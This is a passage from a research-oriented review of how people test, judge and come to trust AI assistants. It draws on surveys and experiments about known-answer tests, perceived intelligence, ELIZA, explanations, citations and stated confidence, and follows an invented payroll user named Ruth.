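| Repeating the same prompt | 39% | Whether its answers are consistent | Whether a consistent answer is correct |

The survey had no item on known-answer questions, so it doesn't show how common they are. About half the respondents improvised their tests, and only 10% had a consistent set of prompts or tasks. People who improvise can still learn a good deal about one model, but they will find it hard to compare it with one they tried last month.

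When asked what mattered most in an answer, 92% of respondents chose correctness, 59% clarity, 41% fit with their own way of working, and 33% tone. These figures reflect what technically minded people say they look for, not how often they verify an answer. A respondent who values correctness may well judge it by whether the answer looks right. Most respondents also trusted their own impressions enough to weigh them against published test scores, with 86% saying they had found a model significantly better or worse than its scores suggested.

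Itzhak and colleagues also collected 40 public comparisons of models: 20 YouTube videos, ten Reddit threads and ten blog posts or news articles. They used language models to pick out each test and then checked the results by hand. The reviewers' prompts differed, for example, in how complex the task was, how much background they gave and how much they left vague. The reviewers also looked for different things, including correctness, clarity, how tiring an answer was to read, whether the model resisted their instructions and how human it seemed. The collection can show only the range of such tests, because the researchers chose reports that described a concrete test and gave a subjective verdict. Unlike Ruth, the reviewers were also writing or filming for an audience.

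### How the wording of a test can change its result

Two people can test the same pair of models and prefer different ones. To study this, Itzhak and colleagues invented four users of coding assistants: a beginner, an intermediate learner, an AI researcher and an advanced developer. A language model rewrote standard programming problems as each user might phrase them. The beginner's version of one problem asked for simple code, short explanations and a few small experiments. Other language models then compared two answers from that user's point of view. If only one answer worked, it won. Otherwise, the judges considered qualities such as clarity and fit with the user's work.

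The beginner preferred OpenAI's GPT-5.1 to its smaller model GPT-OSS-20B in only 3% of cases with the original problems, but in 77% with the rewritten ones. Neutral rewording raised the figure only to 6%, so a change of words alone doesn't explain the reversal. The advanced developer's preference for GPT-5.1 fell from 91% to 58% with the rewritten problems. In a comparison of two Qwen models, however, the beginner's preference stayed at 54%.

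The judges applied each user's criteria to the original problems too, so the change of prompt must have produced these shifts. By default, GPT-5.1 tended to give brief solutions, while the smaller model wrote more like a tutor. Once the beginner asked for explanations, GPT-5.1 presumably supplied them. Ruth could likewise ask a short question about overtime, get a curt reply, and decide that the assistant was bad at explaining things, even though she had not asked for an explanation.

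But no real beginners took part in this experiment. Six graduate students repeated a small sample of the comparisons, and on the original problems they agreed with the language models 89% of the time. On the rewritten problems, they often disagreed with both the models and one another. The human check therefore doesn't support the results for the rewritten prompts, which are the ones that reversed the preferences. It seems safe to conclude that wording can change which answer looks better, but these figures may overstate how often real users would switch models.

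### What a few right answers can show

Suppose Ruth had asked five questions whose answers she already knew, and the assistant had answered them all correctly. If its error rate is *e* and the questions are independent, the chance of five right answers is (1 − *e*)⁵. At an error rate of 45%, that chance is 0.55⁵, or about 5%. By the usual 95% standard, five right answers are therefore compatible with any error rate up to about 45%.

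For *n* right answers and no wrong ones, the limit is 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*). Ruth's overtime question alone is therefore compatible with an error rate of up to 95%. Twenty right answers lower the limit to about 14%, and one wrong answer among the twenty raises it to about 22%. With no wrong answers, Ruth would need 59 right ones to reach 5% and 299 to reach 1%, which is a more sensible target for a payroll.

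The test can't rule out that the assistant is wrong 45% of the time, but it doesn't show that such a high error rate is likely. An assistant that gets one question in five wrong will still answer all five questions correctly about a third of the time. Ruth may have good reasons to expect better, such as years of experience with similar systems, and she would be right to consider them. Her confidence would then come mostly from those reasons and only slightly from the five answers. An interviewer should find out where her confidence came from, because people can easily think a test gave them a belief they already had.

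The questions also have to be independent. If five questions all depend on one table of rates, the assistant will tend to get all of them right or all of them wrong, so together they provide little more evidence than one. Repeating a question provides even less, because an assistant with an outdated rate can give the same wrong figure every time.

### Why test questions are seldom typical

The calculation also assumes that the test questions resemble the ones the user will ask later, but they often don't. Ruth knows the overtime rule because she uses it every week, and the assistant probably has plenty of material on a rule that common. She will rely on the assistant for things she doesn't know, and questions she can already answer don't test it on those. In the interviews by Vereschak and colleagues, some people said that trust becomes relevant when a task is too complex for a person to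 judge the quality of the AI's answer.

The effect can be large. Suppose the assistant gets 1% of routine questions wrong and 30% of unusual ones. If Ruth asks it 20 routine questions, it has an 82% chance of getting them all right. If half of her later questions are unusual, it will be wrong about 15.5% of the time, which is more than the 14% that seemed to be the upper limit based on her test. Such results are more likely with strong current models because they answer nearly all easy questions correctly. An easy test might once have exposed a weak model, but it now provides little evidence of whether a strong one can do a hard task.

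*Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) provides some evidence on how people extend a result from one question to another. Participants estimated how likely an unnamed language model was to answer a question correctly. They then saw how it had answered a different question and could revise their estimate. The researchers collected almost 19,000 such judgments and trained a statistical model to predict them. For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people did not change their estimate. The statistical model predicted a change 46% of the time after a wrong answer and 32% after a right one. In one example, a right answer to a simple question about colours would hardly change what people expected on a hard chemistry question, but a wrong answer probably would change it.

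*Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026) cites two studies in which people thought a system was less accurate if it had made mistakes on easy tasks than if it had made them on hard ones. Easy test questions may appeal to users partly because a failure would seem decisive. A user who reasoned like these participants would conclude very little from a pass, but in practice a user with an hour for testing may forget that the questions were easy.

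People also draw wrong conclusions from one task about how well a model will do on another. In the study by Vafa and colleagues, participants who saw that an unnamed model had correctly answered an economics question requiring a calculation became more confident that it could do basic arithmetic. When the researchers gave Llama-2 both questions, it got the economics right and the arithmetic wrong. It also kept track of which footballer was playing in which position in one problem but failed at an almost identical one. Current models are unlikely to make these mistakes, but they too can have combinations of strengths and weaknesses that would be strange in a person.

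Vafa and colleagues argue that more capable models can be worse for cautious users, because people trust them on questions they get wrong. They calculated how well people's expectations would match each of eight models' answers, giving extra weight to misplaced confidence. GPT-4 ranked first for users who would give a model any question they thought it was more likely than not to get right, and last for users who required 99% confidence. The argument is plausible, but this evidence for it is weak, because all eight models scored between 0.379 and 0.392 in the 99% case and the calculation used a statistical model instead of real users.

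Users can improve their tests without asking hundreds of questions. Ruth could give the assistant the most awkward cases of the past year, which an accountant has since settled, and check its answers against the accountant's. These are known-answer questions too, but they resemble the ones she will need help with. A participant who does something like this unprompted is testing more carefully than one who asks 20 questions about overtime.

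### What to record about each test

The observer should save the exact wording of every question, including follow-ups, since a small change can alter the answer. The observer should also note whether the participant knew the answer beforehand, looked it up afterwards or judged the response by how it read. When a participant compares two systems, the order matters, and so does whether the participant knew which system was which. When a participant repeats a question, the observer should note whether it was in a new conversation, because a model may repeat an answer from earlier in the same conversation.

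Participants who think aloud often mention why they chose a question and what they expected. If they don't, the researcher can ask during the replay. After the session, somebody with the right expertise should check each answer and judge how hard the question was. A record of Ruth's hour might look like this:

| Question | Why it came up | How she judged the answer | What she concluded | Later check |
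|---|---|---|---|---|
| The overtime rule | She knew the answer | From memory | It knows the rules | Correct, but an easy question |
| A baker who works three days one week and two the next | She has staff like this | It looked plausible | It can probably handle irregular weeks | Still needs an accountant |
| The sick-pay rate | The assistant quoted it in an answer | She remembered a different figure | It may be out of date on rates | Wrong, last year's rate |

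The record should also include when the participant stops testing, what they say then, and every task they decide to leave to the system. Comparing these tasks with the tests shows which ones the participant never tested. Ruth decided to let the assistant draft letters to staff, although she hadn't asked it for a letter in any of her tests. She may have been thinking of the tidy paragraphs in its answer about overtime, or she may have assumed that any chatbot can write a letter. The interviewer has to ask her, because the log doesn't record her reasons.

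## When the system seems intelligent

If Ruth let the assistant draft letters because it had written tidy paragraphs about overtime, she judged what it could do from how it wrote. Many users similarly form a general impression that a system is clever, which researchers call perceived intelligence, and use that impression to guess how well the system will handle tasks they haven't tried.

### Where the impression comes from

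Fluent language can make a system seem intelligent. A person who writes clearly about sick pay usually knows something about it, so readers tend to assume the same of a chatbot. People are also impressed when a system correctly interprets an incomplete request, answers immediately, moves easily between subjects or chats like a colleague.

People can come to see an AI system as intelligent on little evidence. In *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues, 2025), 1,100 people in ten countries chatted with GPT-4o for about four minutes on everyday subjects such as food. Afterwards, 90% rated it as intelligent or somewhat intelligent. When participants described in their own words what had made the chatbot seem human or not, about 32% mentioned how the conversation flowed, 24% how well it understood their point of view,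 23% how fast it replied and only 9% its intelligence.

These percentages concern what made the chatbot seem human rather than intelligent, and they include complaints as well as praise. But a few minutes of talk about food gives a system little chance to show knowledge or reasoning, so the high ratings probably depended a good deal on how the conversation flowed and what people already believed about chatbots.

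The range of functions an assistant offers may matter less, at least when users only read about them. In the study of Reddit users described earlier, displaying more functions did not reliably make an assistant seem more capable.

People do take performance into account when they can see it. *When Readability and Source Retention Diverge* (Mao, Shi and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which people judged the intelligence of a poker-playing program more by its play than by the face on the screen. In another, people rated assistants for drivers as more intelligent when they were more reliable. A poker player soon finds out who won the hand, but Ruth may not find out for months whether a sick-pay figure was right.

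### From "it understood me" to "it will be right"

An assistant that understands a badly worded question has done something useful, and a user is right to think better of it. The mistake is to think better of it for every task. A right answer requires the system to understand the request and then to have whatever facts and skills the answer needs. If we ignore lucky guesses, the chance of a right answer is

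P(right) = P(understood) × P(right, if understood).

Suppose Ruth thinks there is an 80% chance that the assistant will understand her question about sick pay, and a 60% chance that it will answer correctly if it does. The chance of a right answer is then 48%. Once she sees that it has understood, the chance rises to 60%, which is still too low to rely on for payroll. If she asks it to make a letter sound kinder, the chance that it understands might still be 80%, but the chance that it then writes a good letter might be 95%. Seeing that it has understood raises the chance of a good letter from 76% to 95%, and she can check the letter by reading it.

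The inference is therefore sound when understanding the request is most of the work. Ruth's tasks differ a good deal in this respect:

| Task | What understanding the request achieves | What else a right answer needs |
|---|---|---|
| Make a letter sound kinder | Nearly everything | Little that Ruth can't see by reading it |
| Sort managers' emails by what they are asking for | Nearly everything | Ruth's categories |
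| State the current sick-pay rate | It identifies which rate she wants | An up-to-date source |
| Work out pay for an irregular working week | It identifies the situation | The right rule and correct arithmetic |

A letter about a new rota needs little beyond what Ruth tells the assistant, but a letter telling a baker how much sick pay to expect also needs the right rate.

The observation is also less informative when the model is better. If Ruth already had good reason to be 99% sure that the assistant would understand her, seeing it do so would raise the chance of a right answer only from 59.4% to 60%. Current assistants interpret ordinary requests well enough that this is often the case. A user who hasn't tried one recently may still be impressed, and the surprise can feel like strong evidence about everything else.

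All this assumes that the system did understand. A reply can also give that impression when it didn't.

### ELIZA and the users who did its understanding for it

The classic example is ELIZA, a program that the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum wrote at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in the 1960s. In *ELIZA*, Weizenbaum (1966) explained how the program worked because he wanted readers to stop finding it magical. It searched each sentence the user typed for keywords. Given "It seems that you hate me", it could apply a rule for sentences with "you" followed later by "me". It put the words between them into a stock phrase to produce "What makes you think I hate you". If it found no keyword, it typed something like "Please go on" or brought back an earlier remark of the user's. The largest dictionary Weizenbaum had tried contained about 50 keywords.

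ELIZA's best-known script imitated a psychotherapist who mostly turns patients' statements back to them. Weizenbaum chose this role because a therapist can appear to know almost nothing about the world. If a patient mentions a long boat ride and the therapist says "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes the therapist has a reason for asking, rather than that the therapist knows nothing about boats. The patient imagines what that reason is and credits the therapist with the knowledge and insight it implies.

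Weizenbaum published a sample conversation in which a user talks about a boyfriend, then a mother and a father. Many readers find it coherent, but in *Contextual Understanding by Computers*, Weizenbaum (1967) pointed out that every reply from the program except the last responded only to the sentence immediately before it. Readers supplied any longer connection themselves.

Weizenbaum reports that some users were very hard to convince that ELIZA was not human, but he doesn't say how many. He also says that his secretary, who had watched him work on the program and knew it was a machine, asked him to leave the room after she had typed a few sentences to it. Weizenbaum took this as a sign of how well the program maintained an illusion of understanding. She may instead have wanted the privacy people want when they write in a diary, which nobody thinks understands them. An interviewer would need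 to ask her what she thought the program could do, and Weizenbaum doesn't report asking.

In his account, such an impression survives because users interpret replies to fit what they already believe about their partner. An odd reply may even improve the partner's image, because the user invents a clever reason for it. The image collapses only when the excuses become too many or contradict each other. Somebody watching Ruth should therefore pay attention when she explains away a strange answer, for example by saying that the assistant must know a rule she doesn't.

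The comparison with ELIZA shows that a smooth conversation isn't enough to establish that a system understands. It doesn't show that a modern assistant's apparent understanding is an illusion, because a modern assistant has abilities that ELIZA lacked. Weizenbaum proposed a better test, which is whether a system can draw valid conclusions from what someone tells it. Ruth could mention that a baker works three days one week and two the next, talk about something else, and later ask how many days' holiday he earns in a year. If the assistant uses an average of two and a half days a week, it has done more than repeat her words, though she would still have to check the holiday rule.

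By 1967 Weizenbaum was arguing that understanding is a matter of degree, and that even people understand one another only well enough for a given purpose. He had also built a new version of ELIZA with a script that revealed misunderstandings instead of hiding them. When a user gave the radius of a ball and asked for its area, the program checked with the user whether to treat the ball as a circle. When the user said no, it suggested a sphere. A question like that makes a system look less clever than a smooth answer would, but it lets the user correct a mistake.

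### When a readable answer leaves something out

Unlike ELIZA's users, participants in the translation study by Mao and colleagues could compare the system's output with a correct answer, because the original text was on the screen. The 306 participants, almost all native English speakers, believed they were testing a system called TransLingo, which appeared to translate an English text into Chinese and then back into English. In fact, the researchers had prepared all the texts in advance.

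Some participants saw simple stories, and others saw passages from the *Meditations* of Marcus Aurelius, whose sentences averaged 72 words. The output came in two versions. ChatGPT-4 rewrote the original to make it easy to read, and a researcher then made a more faithful version by restoring content that the rewrite had lost or simplified. For the *Meditations*, about 14% of the content words in either the original or the readable version appeared in both, compared with 45% for the original and the faithful version.

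Participants rated quality and perceived intelligence from 1 to 7 and trust from 0 to 10. The average ratings were:

| Rating | Simple, readable | Simple, faithful | Complex, readable | Complex, faithful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality | 5.27 | 5.85 | 5.21 | 5.23 |
| Perceived intelligence | 5.81 | 6.21 | 5.64 | 5.54 |
| Trust | 6.70 | 7.43 | 6.73 | 6.57 |

With the simple stories, people thought the more faithful system was better, more intelligent and more trustworthy. With the *Meditations*, there was no reliable difference on any of the three. Mao and colleagues conclude that people can see the evidence without being able to evaluate it. In the four-step model, the cue was available in both cases, but with the harder text people either didn't detect it or didn't use it.

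That interpretation is plausible, but the study has several weaknesses. The researchers tested the two versions in different periods between August 2023 and February 2025, so participants' familiarity with AI may have differed too. Each level of difficulty had only two texts, which differed in style and subject as well as complexity. The comparison of shared words also exaggerates how much meaning was lost, since anyone who puts Marcus Aurelius into plain English has to change most of the words. The faithful version also scored better on other automatic measures, but no experts judged how much meaning either version kept. Some participants may have correctly decided that the readable version was good enough.

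The study also found that people who rated the system as more intelligent tended to trust it more. This finding is less informative than it seems because the two questionnaires overlapped. One of the four intelligence items was about whether the system could provide a useful and accurate translation, and several trust items also concerned accuracy. The question "How smart does this MT system seem?" was used to measure human-likeness, not intelligence or trust. Studies of perceived intelligence are hard to compare without reading the items, since the same label can cover quite different questions.

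If the assistant summarizes three pages of sick-pay rules in five clear sentences, Ruth may notice a missing exception to a rule she knows but not to one she finds hard to follow. An observer can ask her to point to the sentence in the original that supports each sentence in the summary.

### Accuracy and manner over repeated cases

An impression from one answer might fade as a user sees more answers. *It Seems Smart, but It Acts Stupid* (2023) reports an experiment on this, and *Understanding Trust and Reliance Development in AI Advice* (Kahr, Rooks and colleagues, 2024) gives an extended account with a replication. For each of 20 criminal cases, participants estimated the jail time, saw the AI's advice and then estimated again. The researchers varied the accuracy of the advice (high or low) and the style of the accompanying explanation (humanlike or abstract).

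Accuracy made a larger difference than humanlike explanations. Participants trusted and relied on the accurate advice more. Their stated trust in it rose over the 20 cases, and their reliance did not decline. Humanlike explanations had no general effect on trust. They increased reliance on the accurate advice but did not make up for poor accuracy. The replication produced similar results.

Kahr and colleagues also found that trust in earlier cases correlated with trust in later ones, and that trust and reliance each predicted the other. A good start may make later advice look better, but the same pattern could appear if some people are simply more trusting than others. *The Dynamics of Trust and Reliance in Human-AI Interactions* (2025), a dissertation that includes this work and later experiments, reports that early experiences can anchor people's behaviour and delay their adjustment to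 how well a system performs.

These results are encouraging because they suggest that a pleasant manner doesn't easily make up for bad advice. But participants had an advantage over most users, because they had committed to an estimate before seeing the AI's and could compare the two. The explanations were also fixed text. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) points out that open conversation reveals much more about an adviser's competence but also gives the adviser more opportunities to persuade.

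A researcher can use the same procedure by having participants write down their own answers to some tasks before they see the assistant's. The difference between their first and second answers shows how much the advice influenced them. Only some tasks should include this step, because people who have just worked out an answer will probably examine the assistant's more critically than they would at work.

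### Does a human-like manner make people trust a system?

A common worry is that people will think a humanlike system is more intelligent and therefore trust it too much. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues tested part of this in a second experiment, with 400 people in each of six countries: Brazil, Egypt, Germany, India, Japan and the United States. All participants knew they were talking to an AI.

The researchers changed the chatbot in two ways. One change gave it a human name and picture, an informal writing style, and replies that varied in speed and length. The other made it warm and empathetic, and had it ask friendly follow-up questions and adapt to the user's style. Participants talked to a chatbot with both changes, only one or neither.

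People who encountered both changes rated the chatbot as more humanlike than those who encountered neither, by about 0.4 points on a five-point scale, and wrote more to it. But their ratings of its intelligence and competence were not reliably higher, and they did not trust it more with points worth money. The two groups entrusted such similar amounts on average that the researchers could rule out even a fairly small effect (a fifth of a standard deviation).

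The first step of the simple claim doesn't hold, at least for this chatbot, because its manner changed how human it seemed but not how able it seemed. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues suggest that this is why trust didn't increase, though they didn't test that directly. Their suggestion would fit the finding that humanlike explanations helped only accurate advice.

The averages may hide differences between countries. In Brazil, people who talked to a more humanlike chatbot reported more trust, but in Japan, those whose chatbot had only the human name, picture and informal style reported less. These comparisons are exploratory, with about 100 people per version in each country. The Japanese result is also hard to attribute to human-likeness, because participants there did not reliably find even the version with both changes more humanlike. They may have disliked the informal style.

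The experiment measured trust with a trust game, which limits what it can show about someone like Ruth. In a trust game, a player hands over points, hoping the other player will return a fair share. This tests whether people expect the chatbot to be fair more than whether they would believe the sick-pay rate it gives. The conversations were also short, typed and about harmless subjects. Human-likeness could matter more over months, especially for people who seek emotional support and come to think of a chatbot as an artificial human. For a first session at work, researchers have no reason from this evidence to assume that people will overtrust a friendly assistant. People in this experiment also wrote more without trusting more, so longer messages aren't a sign of trust.

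### Tracing the impression in an interview

An interviewer can find out what made the system seem intelligent to a participant by asking about the moment when that impression first appeared. It is best not to ask "Did it seem intelligent?" In the first experiment by Schimmelpfennig and colleagues, 75% of people rated the chatbot as conscious when a questionnaire raised the subject, but fewer than 0.5% mentioned consciousness in their own words. Asking about intelligence could likewise produce an opinion the participant hadn't formed.

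The interviewer should instead search the recording for the participant's own words, such as "clever", "it gets it" or "wow". Some participants say nothing but start to write shorter questions or stop checking answers. If the first such remark comes before any output, the impression came from the participant's expectations. Otherwise, the interviewer replays the minute before the remark and asks two questions:

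- "What had you just seen?"
- "Which of the tasks you'd leave to it, if any, does that tell you something about?"

Without the words "if any", participants may feel obliged to name a task. They usually answer the first question by describing the system's manner, how well it understood a request, or a result they had checked. Only a checked result is direct evidence that the system gets answers right.

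In an invented exchange, Ruth asks an AI assistant, "One of the lads has been off since Tuesday, what do I do about his money?" The assistant replies that this sounds like sick pay and asks which days he normally works. "Clever," says Ruth, "it knew what I meant." She types "Monday to Friday", gets a figure for the week and writes it down without checking it.

The assistant's guess that Ruth meant sick pay is good evidence that it can interpret a hasty message. Its question about working days is some evidence that it knows what the calculation depends on. The figure is no evidence of competence until she compares it with the current rate and a correct calculation. But she wrote the figure down just after calling the assistant clever, so the first reply may have made her more willing to accept the second.

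The interviewer replays Ruth's remark and asks what she had just seen when she made it. "I never mentioned sick pay, and it got there anyway," Ruth says. The interviewer asks which tasks that tells her about. After a moment, she says, "Sorting the managers' emails, because they all write like that. I suppose it doesn't tell me if the rate's right."

Ruth revised her opinion because of the question. The interviewer should therefore ask it only after she has given her last trust rating and decided what to leave to the assistant, and should record any later change separately from her original decision.

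## When the system sounds sure and explains itself

Ruth realised that she couldn't tell from the assistant's cleverness whether its sick-pay rate was right, so she might look for signs in the answer itself. Suppose she asks how much holiday a baker who works three days a week should get. The assistant replies that the baker is "definitely" entitled to 16.8 days a year, gives its confidence as 95%, explains the sum and adds a link. If an interviewer asks why she accepted this, Ruth may say only that it "seemed solid", but she could have been responding to any of those four cues.

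| Cue | In the assistant's answer | What it would have to track |
|---|---|---|
| Confident tone | "Definitely" | The assistant sounds less sure when it is more likely to be wrong |
| Confidence figure | "95%" | About 95 in 100 answers with this figure are right |
| Explanation | The minimum is 5.6 weeks, and 5.6 × 3 = 16.8 | Wrong answers come with noticeably worse explanations |
| Source | A link to a government page | The page exists, is current and states the rule |

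A cue is informative only if it differs between right and wrong answers. Suppose the assistant gets 80% of such questions right, and gives a convincing explanation with 95% of its right answers and 90% of its wrong ones. The chance that a convincingly explained answer is right is then

(0.80 × 0.95) / (0.80 × 0.95 + 0.20 × 0.90) ≈ 0.81.

The explanation has raised the chance that the answer is right by only one percentage point, however much it impresses Ruth. Suppose she then opens the link and finds the rule there. If 95% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones would pass that check, the chance rises to about 93%.

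### From thinking aloud to an experiment

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2025) first watched people to find out which cues they used, then ran an experiment to measure their effects.

In the first study, 16 people with varying knowledge of LLMs thought aloud while using ChatGPT to answer three questions each. One question was whether Paris had hosted the Summer Olympics more often than Tokyo. Participants could ask follow-up questions and open ChatGPT's links but not search the internet themselves. They then tried the questions again with suggested prompts, such as requests for sources or a step-by-step explanation.

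In the first round, ChatGPT's initial answer was right in 34 of 48 cases and wrong in 13, and in one case it didn't answer. Participants eventually agreed with 33 of the right answers and 9 of the wrong ones. They were about as confident when they agreed with a wrong answer (6.15 out of 7, on average) as with a right one (5.97). In the second round, confidence rose in 19 of 47 cases, but only three answers changed.

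The researchers coded what participants said and identified explanations, inconsistencies and sources as the main influences on their reliance. One participant felt more able to rely on an answer the more ChatGPT explained it. Another stopped trusting ChatGPT when it was inconsistent on simple questions. A third had to work out how many grains of rice would lie on the last square of a Go board if the number doubled with each square. This participant accepted ChatGPT's answer at first, then checked the sources and found that ChatGPT had the board size wrong.

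These remarks show how people use the cues but not how much each one matters, because ChatGPT gave different people different answers and often combined several cues. For the experiment, Kim and colleagues therefore prepared answers from a fictional assistant called Theta. They wrote out their design and analysis in advance. Each of the 308 participants answered eight questions with two possible answers, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. Theta's answer was right or wrong, with or without an explanation, and with or without three links. Every participant saw each of the eight combinations once, on randomly assigned questions, and nobody learned during the task which answers were right. The table shows how often participants gave the same answer as Theta.

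| Theta's answer | Answer only | With explanation | With sources | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 67.2% | 78.2% | 73.4% | 79.9% |
| Wrong | 78.2% | 82.8% | 68.2% | 76.9% |

Explanations alone raised agreement with right answers by 11 points and with wrong ones by almost five. Sources alone raised agreement with right answers by six points and lowered it with wrong ones by ten. Without either, people agreed more often with wrong answers than with right ones, probably because the researchers had chosen questions that most people in a pilot study got wrong. Explanations also made people less inclined to ask follow-up questions. When a wrong answer came without sources, 65% wanted to ask one if the answer had no explanation, compared with 28% if it did.

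Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves, which the researchers had not planned. In the one about Brazil, Theta answered yes, then put Brazil's population at about 213 million and South America's at about 430 million. Participants agreed with Theta 69.7% of the time when the explanation of a wrong answer was inconsistent and 83.3% when it was consistent. The contradictions probably caused much of this difference, but with only three such explanations, some of it may be due to the questions.

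Theta was right only half the time, but a current assistant would get most such questions right. If Theta had been right 90% of the time and people had reacted in the same way, they would have answered 63% of questions correctly with the bare answers, 69% with sources, 72% with explanations and 74% with both. Explanations would have helped more than sources only by persuading people to defer to a system that knew more than they did, and would still have made people more likely to accept its mistakes.

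### Do explanations expose errors or just persuade?

Some researchers expect explanations to help users catch errors, since a wrong answer should be harder to support than a right one. Others argue that people are persuaded just by being given an explanation, because they judge it by its fluency instead of working through its reasoning. Both views are right under some conditions.

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) provides some of the best evidence for persuasion. In the study, 122 people read answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or GPT-4o, with the models' ordinary explanations, and estimated the chance that each answer was right. The researchers also calculated each model's internal confidence, which users don't normally see, from the probabilities it assigned to possible answers. They then measured how often a randomly chosen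 right answer got a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would score 50%. The models' internal confidence scored 75% to 78%, while people's estimates scored 59% to 60%.

Another 179 people saw explanations of different lengths. Longer explanations made them more confident in the answers but no better at telling which were right. Their scores averaged 54% with long explanations and 57% with no explanation.

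The gap may be a different size today. The models were older, and Steyvers and colleagues selected questions on which the models' confidence ranged evenly from low to high, so the models were right only 50% to 63% of the time. Most participants also lacked the knowledge to judge the content, so they could do little except react to how an explanation read.

Explanations do expose errors when they include a sign of the mistake that the user can recognise. Anyone who noticed the two population figures could see that Brazil had about half of South America's people, and Ruth can check that 5.6 times three is 16.8. But if the assistant starts from an outdated sick-pay rate, its explanation can be consistent and its arithmetic correct. Unless Ruth knew the current rate or looked it up, the explanation would only make the wrong answer more persuasive.

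An explanation can also give users a false idea of how the system works. In Kim and colleagues' think-aloud study, nine of the 16 participants took ChatGPT's explanations, at least in some cases, as more or less faithful accounts of how it had reached its answers. But an explanation of why an answer is correct doesn't necessarily describe how the model produced it. By contrast, the explanations in AutoCoder, the program that labelled interview transcripts, were meant to show what had influenced its choices. After the session, an interviewer can ask, "How do you think it arrived at this?" The interviewer may learn that a participant trusts the system's process because of an explanation that supports only the answer.

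### Sources that few people open

In the Theta experiment, links to sources reduced reliance on wrong answers even though 189 of the 308 participants never opened one. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a link got the question right 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had links but opened none and 20% for those who had no links. People who opened links may already have been more careful, so this comparison probably exaggerates the benefit of opening them. The links were real, relevant and mostly accurate.

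Links can increase people's trust in an AI's answer even when the links are bad. Li and Aral (2025, *Human Trust in AI Search*) showed 4,927 Americans answers from Google's AI search on subjects such as inflation and vaccines. Reference links increased trust about as much when they were broken or invented as when they were valid. Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025, *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*) had 303 people ask a chatbot their own questions. Some received relevant citations, and others received citations taken at random from earlier participants' questions. Even random citations increased trust in the answers, though less than relevant ones did. Participants checked citations, by moving the mouse over them to see the web address, for only 193 of 1,976 answers. They tended to trust the answers they checked less, but the study can't show whether checking caused their doubt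 or resulted from it.

These findings mostly don't conflict with the Theta experiment, because Li and Aral, like Ding and Facciani's team, measured stated trust, while the lower agreement with Theta's wrong answers reflected reliance. Links also made Theta's users more confident in their own final answers, including when Theta was wrong. It seems that links reassure people in general, and that good links also correct some of the people who read them.

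An answer can also appeal to a source's authority without linking to it, for example by mentioning "official guidance". In *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, Biswas and Lin (2026) searched 368,644 chatbot answers from real conversations in which the user's next message responded to a checkable claim or recommendation. Software found language invoking research, experts or some other authority in 31.9% of the answers and a written web address in 1.33%. A manual check suggested that about a third of the authority phrases were false alarms. The records had also lost some sources that users could originally see, so the true gap was smaller. An observer should still distinguish between a participant who opened a source, one who saw a link and one who only read a mention of a source.

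### Does a confident tone mean anything?

How sure an answer sounds is separate from how warm or friendly it sounds. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) reviews evidence that models hedge little, and cites a 2023 study in which the models' stated confidence averaged about 94%, regardless of how good their explanations were. If a system sounds about equally sure in every answer, Ruth can't use its tone to decide which ones to check.

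People respond to tone when it varies. Steyvers and colleagues showed people answers that began with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", and people's confidence in the answers rose with each step. When the researchers analysed only the cases where the wording matched the model's internal confidence, people's estimates were closer to the model's true accuracy and distinguished better between right and wrong answers. People's own final answers did not improve, however, perhaps because someone who knows that an answer is doubtful may still have no better one.

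Hedges need to appear on the turns where the AI is wrong. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) added hedges only to turns where an AI partner was known to be wrong. Participants' acceptance of wrong turns fell from 59% to 34%, while acceptance of right turns barely changed. When the AI's own uncertainty determined where the hedges went, they appeared on 29 wrong turns and 13 right ones. Acceptance then fell by similar amounts on wrong and right turns, and neither change was statistically reliable.

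In real conversations, hedging seems to have only a small effect on what users do next. Biswas and Lin found that expressions of uncertainty made users slightly more likely to ask for confirmation than to move on. The tendency to ask for confirmation instead of disputing the answer was clearer in conversations about technical problems. But the study couldn't detect checks that people made outside the conversation.

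### When a confidence figure helps

A confidence figure such as "95%" means little unless about 95% of the answers given that figure are right, even though it seems more precise than a confident tone. Researchers call a system calibrated when its figures match its accuracy in this way. Even a calibrated figure helps only if the user has a better option than relying on the answer when the figure is low.

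In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) tested confidence figures before chatbots were common. In their experiment, 72 people used census data to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. Some were shown how many times out of ten the AI was right about similar people, and these figures were well calibrated. Participants who saw the figures relied on the AI more when its confidence was above 80%, while the others relied on it about equally at every confidence level.

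But their final predictions were no more accurate. The AI was right 75% of the time and participants alone 65%, and the cases that were difficult for the AI were also difficult for people. A low figure helped participants spot an unreliable prediction but didn't help them make a better one. In a follow-up, Zhang and colleagues replaced the figures with charts of what had influenced each prediction, but the charts did not noticeably help people decide when to rely on the AI. Only nine people saw the charts, so this is weak evidence against explanations.

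The results were more promising when people could easily correct the system. In *Exploring User Evaluations of Machine Learning Models* (Meyers, Murry and colleagues, 2025), a study with funding from the US Air Force, 130 people checked an AI's labels on pictures of cats and dogs. They had 15 seconds for each page of 15 pictures and lost money for every wrong label that remained. Pictures had a green border if the AI's confidence was at least 80% and a yellow border if it was lower. (The paper calls these confidence levels "confidence intervals", but they are not statistical ranges.) One group worked with a calibrated model, and the other with a model that was highly confident even when it was wrong.

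Afterwards, participants answered four open questions about the system and how they had monitored it. Two researchers, who didn't know which model each participant had used, coded the answers and settled disagreements with a third researcher's help. People with the calibrated model were several times as likely to mention that it was accurate when confident. They wrote more about trusting it and using the colours, and less about checking every picture. One described losing money until they decided to "just focus on the images with the yellow border".

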